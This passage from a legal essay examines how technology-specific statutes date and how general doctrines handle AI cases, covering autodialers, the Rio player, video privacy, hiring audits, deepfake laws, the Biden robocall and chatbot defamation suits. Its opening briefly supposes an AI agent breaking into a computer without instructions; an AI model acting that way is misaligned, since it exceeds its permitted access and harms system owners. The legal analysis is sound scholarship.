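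The British act would also be hard to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a computer without instructions. The basic offense requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorized. A person can commit the 2006 offense by being reckless about the damage, but must still know that their conduct is unauthorized.

### Drafting, amendments and judges

The CFAA's drafters deserve some credit for using general terms. Their definition of a computer was open-ended enough to include phones, and "access" was general enough to apply to an AI browser that nobody could have described in 1986. But people could also read those terms as making it a crime to lie on a social network or check the news at work. As Kerr shows, Congress seems not to have noticed that it had a choice between a narrow and a broad meaning.

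Amendments kept the CFAA from becoming obsolete. Without the 1996 change, it would have covered an arbitrary collection of machines just as most people were going online. But the major amendments all extended the list of protected computers, crimes or remedies, and none explained when access to a public website is unauthorized, a problem Kerr had described in detail by 2003.

Judges supplied the definition, and they are the main reason the statute still operates within tolerable limits. They dismissed the conviction based on MySpace's terms, stopped treating access with a bad motive as hacking, and kept public web pages outside the statute's scope. This process was slow and expensive. For decades, the same federal crime meant different things in different parts of the country, and a company with a good lawyer could use the uncertainty to threaten a smaller competitor.

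The rule of lenity also lets judges narrow an unclear criminal statute but discourages them from extending one. They could therefore free Perplexity's customers from the fear of prosecution far more easily than they could hold someone criminally liable for an agent that breaks into a computer on its own. Congress would have to create that offense, and it would first have to decide how much care a person must take before deploying an agent.

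## How technical definitions in statutes go out of date

The definition of a computer in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still covers a modern phone because its list of techniques ends with a general phrase. Many other technical definitions have not lasted as well. An industry may switch to another method of doing the same thing, or a new device that the definition doesn't cover may replace the old one. Sometimes the product disappears and people apply the old words to something else. Companies may also organize their work to stay outside the definition. A drafter who protects a law against one of these failures can easily make another more likely.

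### Telemarketers stopped generating numbers

In 1991, telemarketers could use machines that generated telephone numbers, at random or in sequence, and dialed them. These machines sometimes called emergency lines or tied up every line in an office with consecutive numbers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of that year therefore restricted calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which it defines as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and dial those numbers.

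Companies later built databases of customers' numbers, and their software could dial directly from them. Facebook used this method to text people warnings about logins to their accounts from new devices. Noah Duguid received these warnings although he had never had a Facebook account, and he could not make them stop. He sued under the 1991 act, and the Ninth Circuit accepted his argument that the words about a number generator apply only to "produce". On that reading, a machine that merely stores numbers and dials them is an autodialer.

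In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. The Court held that a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list, so the equipment must use a number generator whether it stores numbers or produces them. Justice Sotomayor added that Duguid's reading "would capture virtually all modern cell phones", as quoted by the news site Law & Crime. Duguid had warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", likely to be outdated soon. The Court replied that, even if he was right, it could not rewrite the act to update it.

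Whether the definition failed depends on its purpose. The Court thought its reading matched the particular dangers Congress had identified, which were calls to emergency lines and blocked switchboards. If those were the only concern, the definition still serves its purpose, though there are fewer such cases for it to cover. But Congress also worried about intrusive telemarketing more broadly, and an unwanted text is just as intrusive however the sender's equipment found the number. After the ruling, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo complained that companies could now send people unwanted calls and texts around the clock, according to the news site Rappler.

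Florida's legislature tried broader wording a few months later. Its 2021 telemarketing law covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, which arguably included any software that dials from a list. Many class actions followed, and in 2023 the legislature narrowed the phrase to "selection and dialing".

The 1991 act's separate restriction on calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" has aged much better. In February 2024, less than three weeks after robocalls imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this phrase includes AI-generated voices, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent. Congress did not have voice cloning in mind in 1991, but the FCC did not need a new statute to cover it.

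Both phrases refer to technology, but the one about voices describes what someone hears on answering the phone, while the one about number generators describes a step inside the caller's equipment. Callers could change that step without the recipient noticing. But callers who give up artificial voices have to hire people to talk, which removes much of what made robocalls cheap.

The FCC's ruling is less secure than it was in 2024, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges don't have to follow the agency's reading of the act. A defendant would still struggle to persuade a judge that a synthetic voice is not artificial. The phrase would not have helped Duguid, though, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that a text message has no "voice".

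### A music player that copied from the wrong kind of object

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay a royalty on each machine and build in a system to prevent copies of copies. In return, consumers could make private copies without being sued. The act failed because of a chain of definitions, and Bennett Moses uses it as an example of a valid law that misses most of the copying it was meant to address.

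In 1998 Diamond Multimedia brought out the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music. Its owner loaded it with MP3 files from a computer. The Recording Industry Association of America sued because Diamond had neither paid the royalty nor built in the copying controls. In *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond after working through the definitions:

1. The act covered a device only if it could copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission.
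2. A digital musical recording was a physical object containing "only sounds" and material incidental to them. A compact disc or a digital tape would qualify.
3. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which also contains programs and documents, so a hard drive is not a digital musical recording.
4. The Rio could not record from a transmission such as a radio broadcast, so the act did not cover it.

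The act did not cover computers either, because people don't buy them primarily to record music. They could therefore copy a song from a disc to a hard drive and then to a Rio without using any device the act regulated.

The act's definitions excluded computers. This mattered little in 1992, when a typical home computer's drive could hold only a few minutes of uncompressed music, at about ten megabytes a minute. By 1999, drives were far larger and the MP3 format had reduced the size of a song by about nine-tenths. The exclusion began to matter as the computer became the main place where people kept music.

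The trial judge had warned that any manufacturer could escape the act by routing music through a computer. The Ninth Circuit accepted that this might be true, but wrote that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Congress had deliberately kept general-purpose computers out of a scheme for audio recorders. With better forecasting, legislators might have foreseen the consequences of this exclusion. But computer makers might still have refused to accept royalties and copying controls, so the act might not have passed without the exclusion.

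### A video-store law on the internet

In 1987 a video-store clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 movies rented by Robert Bork, President Reagan's Supreme Court nominee. The resulting article angered Democrats and Republicans, and Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year (Kunzelman 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The act restricts what a "video tape service provider" may disclose about the videos its customers watch.

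The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, published on GovInfo, defines a "video tape service provider" as a business that rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The last five words allowed the act to remain applicable after cassettes fell out of use. When viewers sued the streaming service Hulu, it argued that "materials" must be physical objects. In 2012 a federal magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, held that the phrase concerns the video content, not how it reaches the viewer, according to the legal publisher Mondaq (2012). The Benton Institute's *In a Blow to Hulu, Judge Rules Video Privacy Law Applies Online* quotes her reference to Congress's concern for privacy "in an evolving technological world".

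That extension was fairly easy to defend, because a streaming service does what a video store did and collects the same information about its customers. The current dispute goes further. Michael Salazar signed up for a free newsletter from 247Sports.com, a sports news site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. He alleges that a Meta pixel, a piece of tracking code, made his browser send Facebook his Facebook ID and the page's address (National Law Review, *Supreme Court to Define Who Counts as a Consumer under VPPA*, 2026). Facebook could then link his name to a particular video.

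The act protects a "consumer", defined as "any renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from a provider. Salazar argues that a newsletter is a service and that he subscribed to it. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and limited "goods or services" to audiovisual ones, according to the law firm Smith Anderson's *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Major Privacy Case*. The newsletter did not qualify because Salazar had not alleged that it gave him access to the videos, which anyone could watch without subscribing.

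When the Video Privacy Protection Act passed in 1988, there was little reason to argue about whether a "subscriber" to a provider's "services" had to be subscribing to videos, because a video store's customers were almost certainly there for videos. Now newspapers, shops and sports sites post clips, and many of their subscribers signed up for something else. The Act's dated wording about cassettes has caused less trouble than "subscriber" and "services", which don't refer to any technology. Similarly, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has led to more disputes over "access" than over "computer".

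Potential damages also help to explain why lawyers revived an act about video stores. *Does a video store privacy law apply online?* (Mark, 2026) reports that Salazar wants $2,500 for himself and for each person in his position. A popular website may have millions of registered users. Congress could have updated the definitions in 2013, when it amended the act to let customers consent online, but it kept the reference to cassettes.

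Two appeals courts have adopted the broad reading of "consumer" and two the narrow one. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to settle the question and heard the case on October 14. Justice Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could ask for consent. Justice Alito asked why so many lower-court judges had rejected such a literal reading. Salazar's lawyer answered that judges were reluctant to believe Congress meant what it said.

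Reporters interpreted the argument differently. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the justices would probably side with Salazar, though several might also limit such lawsuits. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasized the justices' fear of a flood of litigation against many kinds of company. The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (2025) showed no decision by November 20, 2026.

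A victory for Salazar would leave other definitions in the act unsettled. According to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA “Consumers”* (2026), litigants have also spent five years disputing which businesses count as video tape service providers and whether data from cookies identifies a person. Paramount calls Salazar's theory an attempt to turn a rule for rental stores into a ban on targeted advertising. Consumer advocates reply that Congress wrote broadly so that the act could adapt. Both descriptions are plausible, because broad wording makes it easier both to adapt a statute to new technology and to stretch it beyond its purpose.

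### Employers who decide whether the law applies to them

New York City's Local Law 144 took a different approach to definition. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

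The law's list of techniques includes machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics and artificial intelligence, which is so broad that an employer could hardly avoid the law by changing software. The deciding requirement is that the tool issue a "simplified output", such as a score, that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under a 2023 rule from the city's consumer protection department, which enforces the law, an employer is covered if it relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

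Suppose a bank scores job applicants with software and also considers an interview and a work sample. If the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, the bank needs an audit. If the bank lowers the score to 30 percent and raises the interview to 40, it no longer needs one, although the score may still determine the outcome in many close cases. The bank can make this change quickly, and applicants can't see it.

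To measure what employers did in the law's early months, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit that they could find.

The study could not determine how many of the employers without a posted audit broke the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of software, might use it in a way that fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring its duty. Wright and colleagues called this condition "null compliance". They also found that almost all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Under a common rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. Employers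 with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, but the published audits can't show whether they did.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that weak enforcement was a large part of the problem. The audit covered the city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, when the department received only two complaints about these tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

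These findings make it harder to blame the definition alone. Some employers probably did arrange their hiring to fall outside it, but others may have ignored a law that nobody was enforcing. The definition still made enforcement difficult, because coverage depended on how much weight an employer gave a score. Enforcement relied on complaints, but only the employer knew that weight, so the people entitled to complain couldn't tell whether they had grounds to.

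### Hawaii's list of AI techniques

Hawaii's Act 191, the election-deepfake law that a federal court blocked on free-speech grounds in January 2026, shows how quickly a definition of AI can date. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii reproduces it. Deceptive media had to be the product of one of three things:

- "Generative adversarial network techniques", or any other machine-learning method that turns one image into another with the help of convolutional neural networks
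- "Artificial intelligence"
- "Digital technology"

The first item describes deepfakes as people made them in the late 2010s. The convolutional neural networks it names pass small filters across an image to find local patterns such as edges, then combine them into larger shapes such as eyes and faces. Early face-swapping programs used these networks to turn a picture of one person into a matching picture of another, so it made sense for the item to describe a source image and its translation.

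Most newer generators use diffusion, and many rely mainly on transformers rather than convolution. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, can relate any part of an image to any other. Newer generators can also work from a written prompt, so if somebody types a request for a video of the governor accepting a bribe, there may be no source image for the program to translate.

Even so, a prosecutor could make a case under the first item. Many diffusion systems compress images with a convolutional network. Developers have trained some of these compressors against a second network trained to detect poor copies, a method borrowed from adversarial networks. A court would have to hear experts argue about whether that makes the result a product of "generative adversarial network techniques", even though a voter who believed the video would be deceived either way.

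Diffusion was already the standard method when Hawaii passed Act 191 in 2024, so the most technical part of the definition was out of date from the start. The other two items are broad enough to make up for this. "Artificial intelligence" covers diffusion and probably whatever replaces it. "Digital technology" covers everything in the first two items as well as ordinary editing software, which makes the technical language unnecessary.

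The drawback of the term "digital technology" was its breadth. Judge Park's objection that it could include even minor changes to an image is somewhat overstated. A brightened photograph would not meet the act's other requirements, because the content also had to be an advertisement and make a reasonable viewer believe that someone had done or said something false. But the term set no real limit on how the content was made, so only the other requirements narrowed the act, and they included the vague test of electoral harm.

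General phrases at the end of a list don't all have this effect. The video privacy act covers cassettes "or similar audio visual materials", and the word "similar" lets a judge compare new material with cassettes and include a streamed film but not a restaurant menu. Hawaii's third item had no such word. The state could have covered AI "or any similar technique for producing a realistic false depiction", which would have included diffusion without including every digital edit. People would still have argued about the boundary, but the arguments would have been about realism and falsehood, which were the reasons for the law.

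European lawmakers dropped a similar list before the AI Act became law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by an annex of techniques, which included machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical approaches. Critics pointed out that "statistical approaches" could cover much ordinary software. The final act of 2024 refers instead to a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. That wording should last longer, though regulators must still explain which programs infer and which only calculate.

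### What scholars mean by an obsolete law

Legal scholars often call laws obsolete without defining the term. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works published between 1930 and 2024 that described legal rules as obsolete. The older works were mostly about how to get rid of statutes that had outlived their purpose. Guido Calabresi made the most ambitious proposal in 1982, that courts should treat old statutes like their own precedents and revise those that no longer fit the surrounding law. American courts never fully adopted the idea and remain far from it, as the Supreme Court's refusal to modernize the robocall statute shows.

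Most of the works published since 2000 are about technology, and they ask how to make a rule last. By comparing their examples, Salvador identified four ways in which a rule becomes obsolete:

| What happens to the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| People are less likely to obey it | Cheap digital copying made copyright harder to enforce |
| It no longer achieves its aim | Wiretapping law protected messages in transit, and a court held that this did not cover email stored on a computer seized by the Secret Service |
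| Its purpose disappears | Paternity tests removed the uncertainty behind California's old presumption about a husband's children |
| It starts to cause harm | A landowner's rights "up to the heavens" would have blocked air travel |

Salvador concludes that a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to have mostly desirable effects. The definitions of the number generator and the audio recorder fit this account well, since both stopped achieving at least one of their aims when methods changed. The video privacy act is harder to classify. If Paramount is right, the act now causes harm that Congress never anticipated, but if Salazar is right, it is doing what Congress intended and is not obsolete. Salvador accepts that people will disagree in such cases, because they have to decide what a rule is for before they can judge how well it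 works.

The definition also helps separate obsolescence from bad design. An employer could escape Local Law 144 by adjusting the weight of a score, even if technology had not changed since the law passed. Hawaii's first item was already outdated when the legislature adopted it. Periodic review would help with the robocall statute, but Local Law 144 and the Hawaii law needed better drafting at the start.

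Salvador's sample can't show how often technical definitions fail. He searched for works that used the word "obsolete" or a closely related word, so definitions that kept working had little chance of appearing. Comparing technology-specific laws with technology-neutral ones would also require counting the successes of both as well as their failures.

In *Technological Change and the Design of Plant Variety Protection Regimes* (2007), Mark Janis and Stephen Smith argued that intellectual-property systems designed for a single industry are especially likely to become outdated. Their example was the law that gives plant breeders exclusive rights to sell new varieties. The law relies on the concept of a "variety", which breeders traditionally identified by a plant's physical traits. As breeders began working directly with genes, the concept fitted their work less well. Janis and Smith proposed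 replacing the system with general principles of unfair competition, which courts could adapt more easily.

Janis and Smith's position went against international practice and the prevailing view among scholars, many of whom wanted intellectual-property rules tailored to particular industries. Helfer (2007), in *The Demise and Rebirth of Plant Variety Protection*, a reply published alongside their article, pointed out that 64 nations had by then joined the treaty system that Janis and Smith considered obsolete, and that the United States was pressing others to join. Plant breeders opposed replacing physical traits with genetic markers as the basis of protection.

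Helfer largely accepted Janis and Smith's diagnosis but questioned the cause. They had not separated two features of the plant system, its special rules and its restriction to a single industry, and he suspected that the second was the more serious problem. Companies that have learned a set of rules and built their business around them have a reason to defend those rules even after they stop serving the public, and a small, organized industry is good at lobbying. Detailed, formal rules add to the problem because they adapt least to new technology.

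On this view, rewriting a statute in general terms only partly solves the problem. Helfer warned that plant breeders could still influence unfair-competition principles written solely for them. He also saw some evidence of the same lag in nominally general systems, where judges had adjusted the rules to suit particular industries. The audio-recording act gives his argument some support, because its least durable feature was an exclusion for computers that Congress had deliberately included. But one plant-breeding system and one recording law are a small basis for a general theory, and neither Helfer nor Janis and Smith tested the claim against a broad sample of industry-specific laws.

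## How general legal doctrines deal with new technology

Janis and Smith's proposal for plant breeders depended on judges adapting general principles to inventions nobody had foreseen. Judges already do this in most areas of law, because a court can't turn a case away just because its facts are new. Since 2023 people have brought claims over chatbots and cloned voices under old rules on defamation, defective products, telephone calls and elections. Defendants have rarely fallen outside those rules because the technology was new. More often, the difficulty has been with one element of a claim, such as fault.

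### Elements and analogies

When a case involves new technology, a court usually needs only to check the facts against each element of the existing rule, meaning each fact that a claimant or prosecutor must prove. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, mentions a murderer who lures his victim by email. The elements of murder are the same as if he had telephoned.

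If an element of a legal doctrine doesn't clearly fit a new technology, the court looks for a similar older case. In 2001, a Massachusetts court accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier judges had accepted a typed name on a telegram.

The telex, a machine that sent typed messages instantly, was hard to fit into existing contract law. English courts had held that an acceptance by telephone takes effect when and where the other side receives it, but they applied a different rule to letters. A telex was instant like a telephone call but written like a letter, and in 1955 a court applied the telephone rule to it. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that there was a good argument for the letter rule, and that before the judgment a careful lawyer could only have told a client that the law was unclear.

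Crootof and Ard advise judges to compare only the traits that matter to the rule in question. A wagon and a car both have four wheels, which is relevant to a rule about axles but not to a speed limit. People can disagree, however, about which traits matter. In 2014 the Supreme Court heard a copyright case against Aereo, which rented small antennas to subscribers so they could watch broadcast television over the internet. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and video recorder, which earlier courts had found lawful. The majority compared it to cable television and held that it infringed. The dissent compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, which suggested that any infringement was the customers' doing. Each comparison was partly accurate, and the choice among them largely decided the case.

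### Courts and legislatures compared

Bennett Moses imagines a rule that the driver of a horse-drawn carriage who hits a pedestrian must pay for the injury, however carefully he drove. If the rule were in a statute, it probably wouldn't cover cars, even if the legislature had passed it because fast, heavy vehicles are dangerous. If it came from earlier judgments, a court could extend it to cars because they pose the same danger. In a similar real case from 1916, cited by Crootof and Ard, a federal court in Montana held that a law on forfeiting wagons used to carry liquor did not cover an automobile.

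Judge-made law is more flexible than statute because it has no official text, so a later judge can restate a rule, extend it or make an exception when the reason for the rule doesn't apply. A judge interpreting a statute can't go beyond its words. Bennett Moses gives the example of an Australian fertility law that covered only procedures that transfer an embryo or other material to "the body of a woman". If doctors learned to use an artificial womb, none of the safeguards would apply until the legislature amended the law.

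Legislatures are more flexible than courts when they create a rule. They can ban a product, set up a licensing system or write a complete scheme with exceptions. A judge can only develop existing principles in small steps, and learns about the technology mainly from the parties and their experts. An unusual case can therefore produce a bad rule. A new judge-made rule also applies to conduct before the judgment, which may surprise the losing party.

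Bennett Moses also expects courts to strike a fairer balance than legislatures on questions such as liability for online defamation, because lobbying on them is likely to be one-sided. Before anyone has been defamed online, hardly anybody has enough at stake to lobby for a law that protects victims. Internet companies know they will carry some defamatory posts, so they have a strong reason to lobby for protection from liability. In a lawsuit, the victim and the company both have a lot at stake, and both usually have a lawyer.

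She concludes that legislatures should generally wait to see what the courts do and step in if the results are bad. They should act sooner if the outdated rule is itself a statute, if uncertainty is causing serious harm, or if a technology is so dangerous that it may need a ban.

Her comparison only partly supports technology-neutral rules. Many of the neutral rules in AI litigation are statutes, including those on voter suppression and consumer deception, so judges can't rework them as they could the carriage rule. Even a statute that doesn't mention any technology can fail to apply because one of its words doesn't fit the case.

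### The New Hampshire robocall

Several technology-neutral rules applied to the January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a New Orleans magician made the recording for $150 with commercial voice-cloning software. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Kramer's contractors made 9,581 calls with it. The message told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

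New Hampshire prosecutors used general election law to charge Steven Kramer over robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden. The state Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced the charges in May 2024. By the time of the trial, Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reports that these charges came from several counties. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to warn people about AI.

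In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden of all charges (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The national Democratic Party had refused to sanction the primary, so his lawyers called it a meaningless straw poll that the voter-suppression law didn't cover. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot.

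Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them, but none of those arguments depended on the use of AI. Kramer could have raised the same defense under a statute against AI-generated impersonation of "a candidate". The acquittal is therefore weak evidence that New Hampshire needed a technology-specific law, though it does show that a technology-neutral law can fail in a case close to what it was written to prevent.

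The Federal Communications Commission penalized Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits sending false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was serious. Unlike ordinary fraud law, the act doesn't require that anyone believed the lie. Kramer violated it by displaying a false telephone number, and the cloned voice was evidence of his intent. He could have played the same recording without violating this act if he had displayed his own number.

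Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse the consultant, Kramer, of violating the 1991 robocall law. Only months earlier, the agency had interpreted that law's restriction on artificial voices to cover AI. Kramer told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay his fine. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

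Voters did use the 1991 law. The League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call sued in March 2024. A magistrate judge's recommendation in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025) found Kramer liable on all four claims:

- The Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibits attempts to intimidate or coerce voters.
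- The 1991 act prohibits most calls to homes that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent.
- One state law requires recorded political messages to identify who is responsible for them.
- Another prohibits misrepresenting the origin of a political call.

The acquittal didn't prevent this result, because the civil claims relied on different statutes and a lower standard of proof. All three voters had recognized the fake and voted anyway. Each received $7,500, triple the basic statutory amount, because Kramer had acted knowingly. The district judge approved the recommendation in November 2025, 22 months after the calls.

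The judgment against Kramer is a fairly weak precedent, although the League of Women Voters called it a critical one and pointed to its nationwide injunction. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. It also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation had filed a brief accusing the plaintiffs of twisting a provision "aimed at preventing racist political violence" (*Response in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Objections*, 2024), and a defendant who contested the case might have won on that point. The claim about artificial voices was much safer because the plaintiffs had to show only the kind of call and that nobody had agreed to receive it.

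### Defamation by a chatbot

A defamation claimant must prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about her to someone else, with the required degree of fault, and that it harmed her reputation. A private person must usually prove negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Fault is the hardest element to apply to AI. A newspaper reporter has beliefs about whether a story is true, but nobody at an AI company has read a chatbot's answer before the user sees it.

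The first American ruling to address the problem in detail favored the developer. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out the court's reasons:

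- A reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings.
- Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. The court rejected his argument that it was negligent to release a model known to make mistakes, since that would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was.
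- OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors, so it had not acted with actual malice.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to be much of a guide to stronger ones. He also notes that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, no more suits of this kind will succeed. That would be strange, because companies promote chatbots as useful sources of information, and many users believe what they read despite the small print. The Georgia ruling doesn't go that far, because it depended on what one skeptical journalist knew.

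Later claimants have done better at the first stage. In July 2026 Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents. Starbuck claims, citing the chatbot as his source, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. Adams thought it too early to rule out that an AI tool could understand its own programming. That is a generous assumption, since the chatbot could also invent facts about how it was programmed.

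James Keene's defamation suit against Google in Illinois concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. In January 2026, Google argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). The judge let part of the case proceed in September. Keene filed a new complaint in October, alleging that the summaries still described him as serving a life sentence long after he had told Google that this was false, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

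Notice of this kind is probably the best way to establish fault. A company that ignores a specific complaint is easier to call reckless than one whose model makes an unexpected mistake. But a model generates each answer anew and may repeat the accusation in different words, so a court must still decide how much the company had to prevent once it knew of the first version.

Publication is a simpler element. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a response to a single user may be enough if the law treats the company as the speaker. A Munich court treated Google as the speaker in 2026, when it held that AI Overviews are Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The ruling is preliminary, and Google is contesting it (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated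 Claims*).

### When software counts as a product

Product liability does not depend on the company's state of mind, and in its strict form, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. This doctrine is hard to apply to AI because courts developed the concept of a "product" for physical goods such as cars and tools. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court reasoned that the ideas in the book were not a product, although the physical book was.

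A chatbot resembles both a book and a machine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

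This distinction gives claimants a way to pursue their cases, but it will be hard to apply because a chatbot's tone and its tendency to continue a harmful conversation come from its design, yet users experience them only as words. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Other families have sued OpenAI on similar theories, beginning with the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. OpenAI replied that Adam had violated its terms of use, which raises the question of how much misuse a designer must expect. A Florida pastor's claim against the company looks more like the mushroom case. He alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT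 Health Advice*. If he relied on product liability, he would have to persuade a court that the bad advice was a product defect and not just a false idea.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly defines software as a product, settling a question that courts would otherwise have argued about for years. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and remains technology-neutral in most respects.

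### Unfair and deceptive practices

Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission Act has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and most states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

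These definitions work well when a company makes false claims about its AI. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. Unfairness also covers careless use of AI, so the Commission didn't need a facial-recognition statute to act against Rite Aid. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and in 2023 it accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

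The "practice" element is harder to apply when a company supplies a general tool and a customer does the deceiving. In 2024 the Commission accused Rytr, a writing service, of giving subscribers the means to generate fake consumer reviews. Two commissioners dissented, and the agency withdrew the order in December 2025, after a change of administration. The statute's broad wording allowed the agency to act against a new service, and later to reverse that decision under new leadership, without Congress changing the law.

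State enforcement can partly make up for such changes. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law and other laws. State officials don't have to prove that a chatbot is a "product", but they must still connect the harm to something the company did or represented.

### Intimate images

Technology-neutral rules left a clearer gap when people began posting private sexual images without consent. Suppose a man publishes a video that his former girlfriend sent him. She can't sue for defamation, because the video is genuine. Copyright helps only if she recorded it herself, and many harassment laws require repeated conduct directed at the victim. She might sue for invasion of privacy, but a lawsuit is expensive, he may have no money, and damages can't undo the exposure.

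States responded with specific criminal laws, and their highest courts have generally upheld them. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the defendant had sent nude pictures of a woman her former fiancé was involved with to his relatives. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's law under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that it regulated a privacy violation and not a point of view. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the defendant had used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video, which was sent to 44 people and posted online. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that state's law even under strict scrutiny, the test that the election-deepfake laws failed. Masnick prefers this law to Minnesota's nudification ban.

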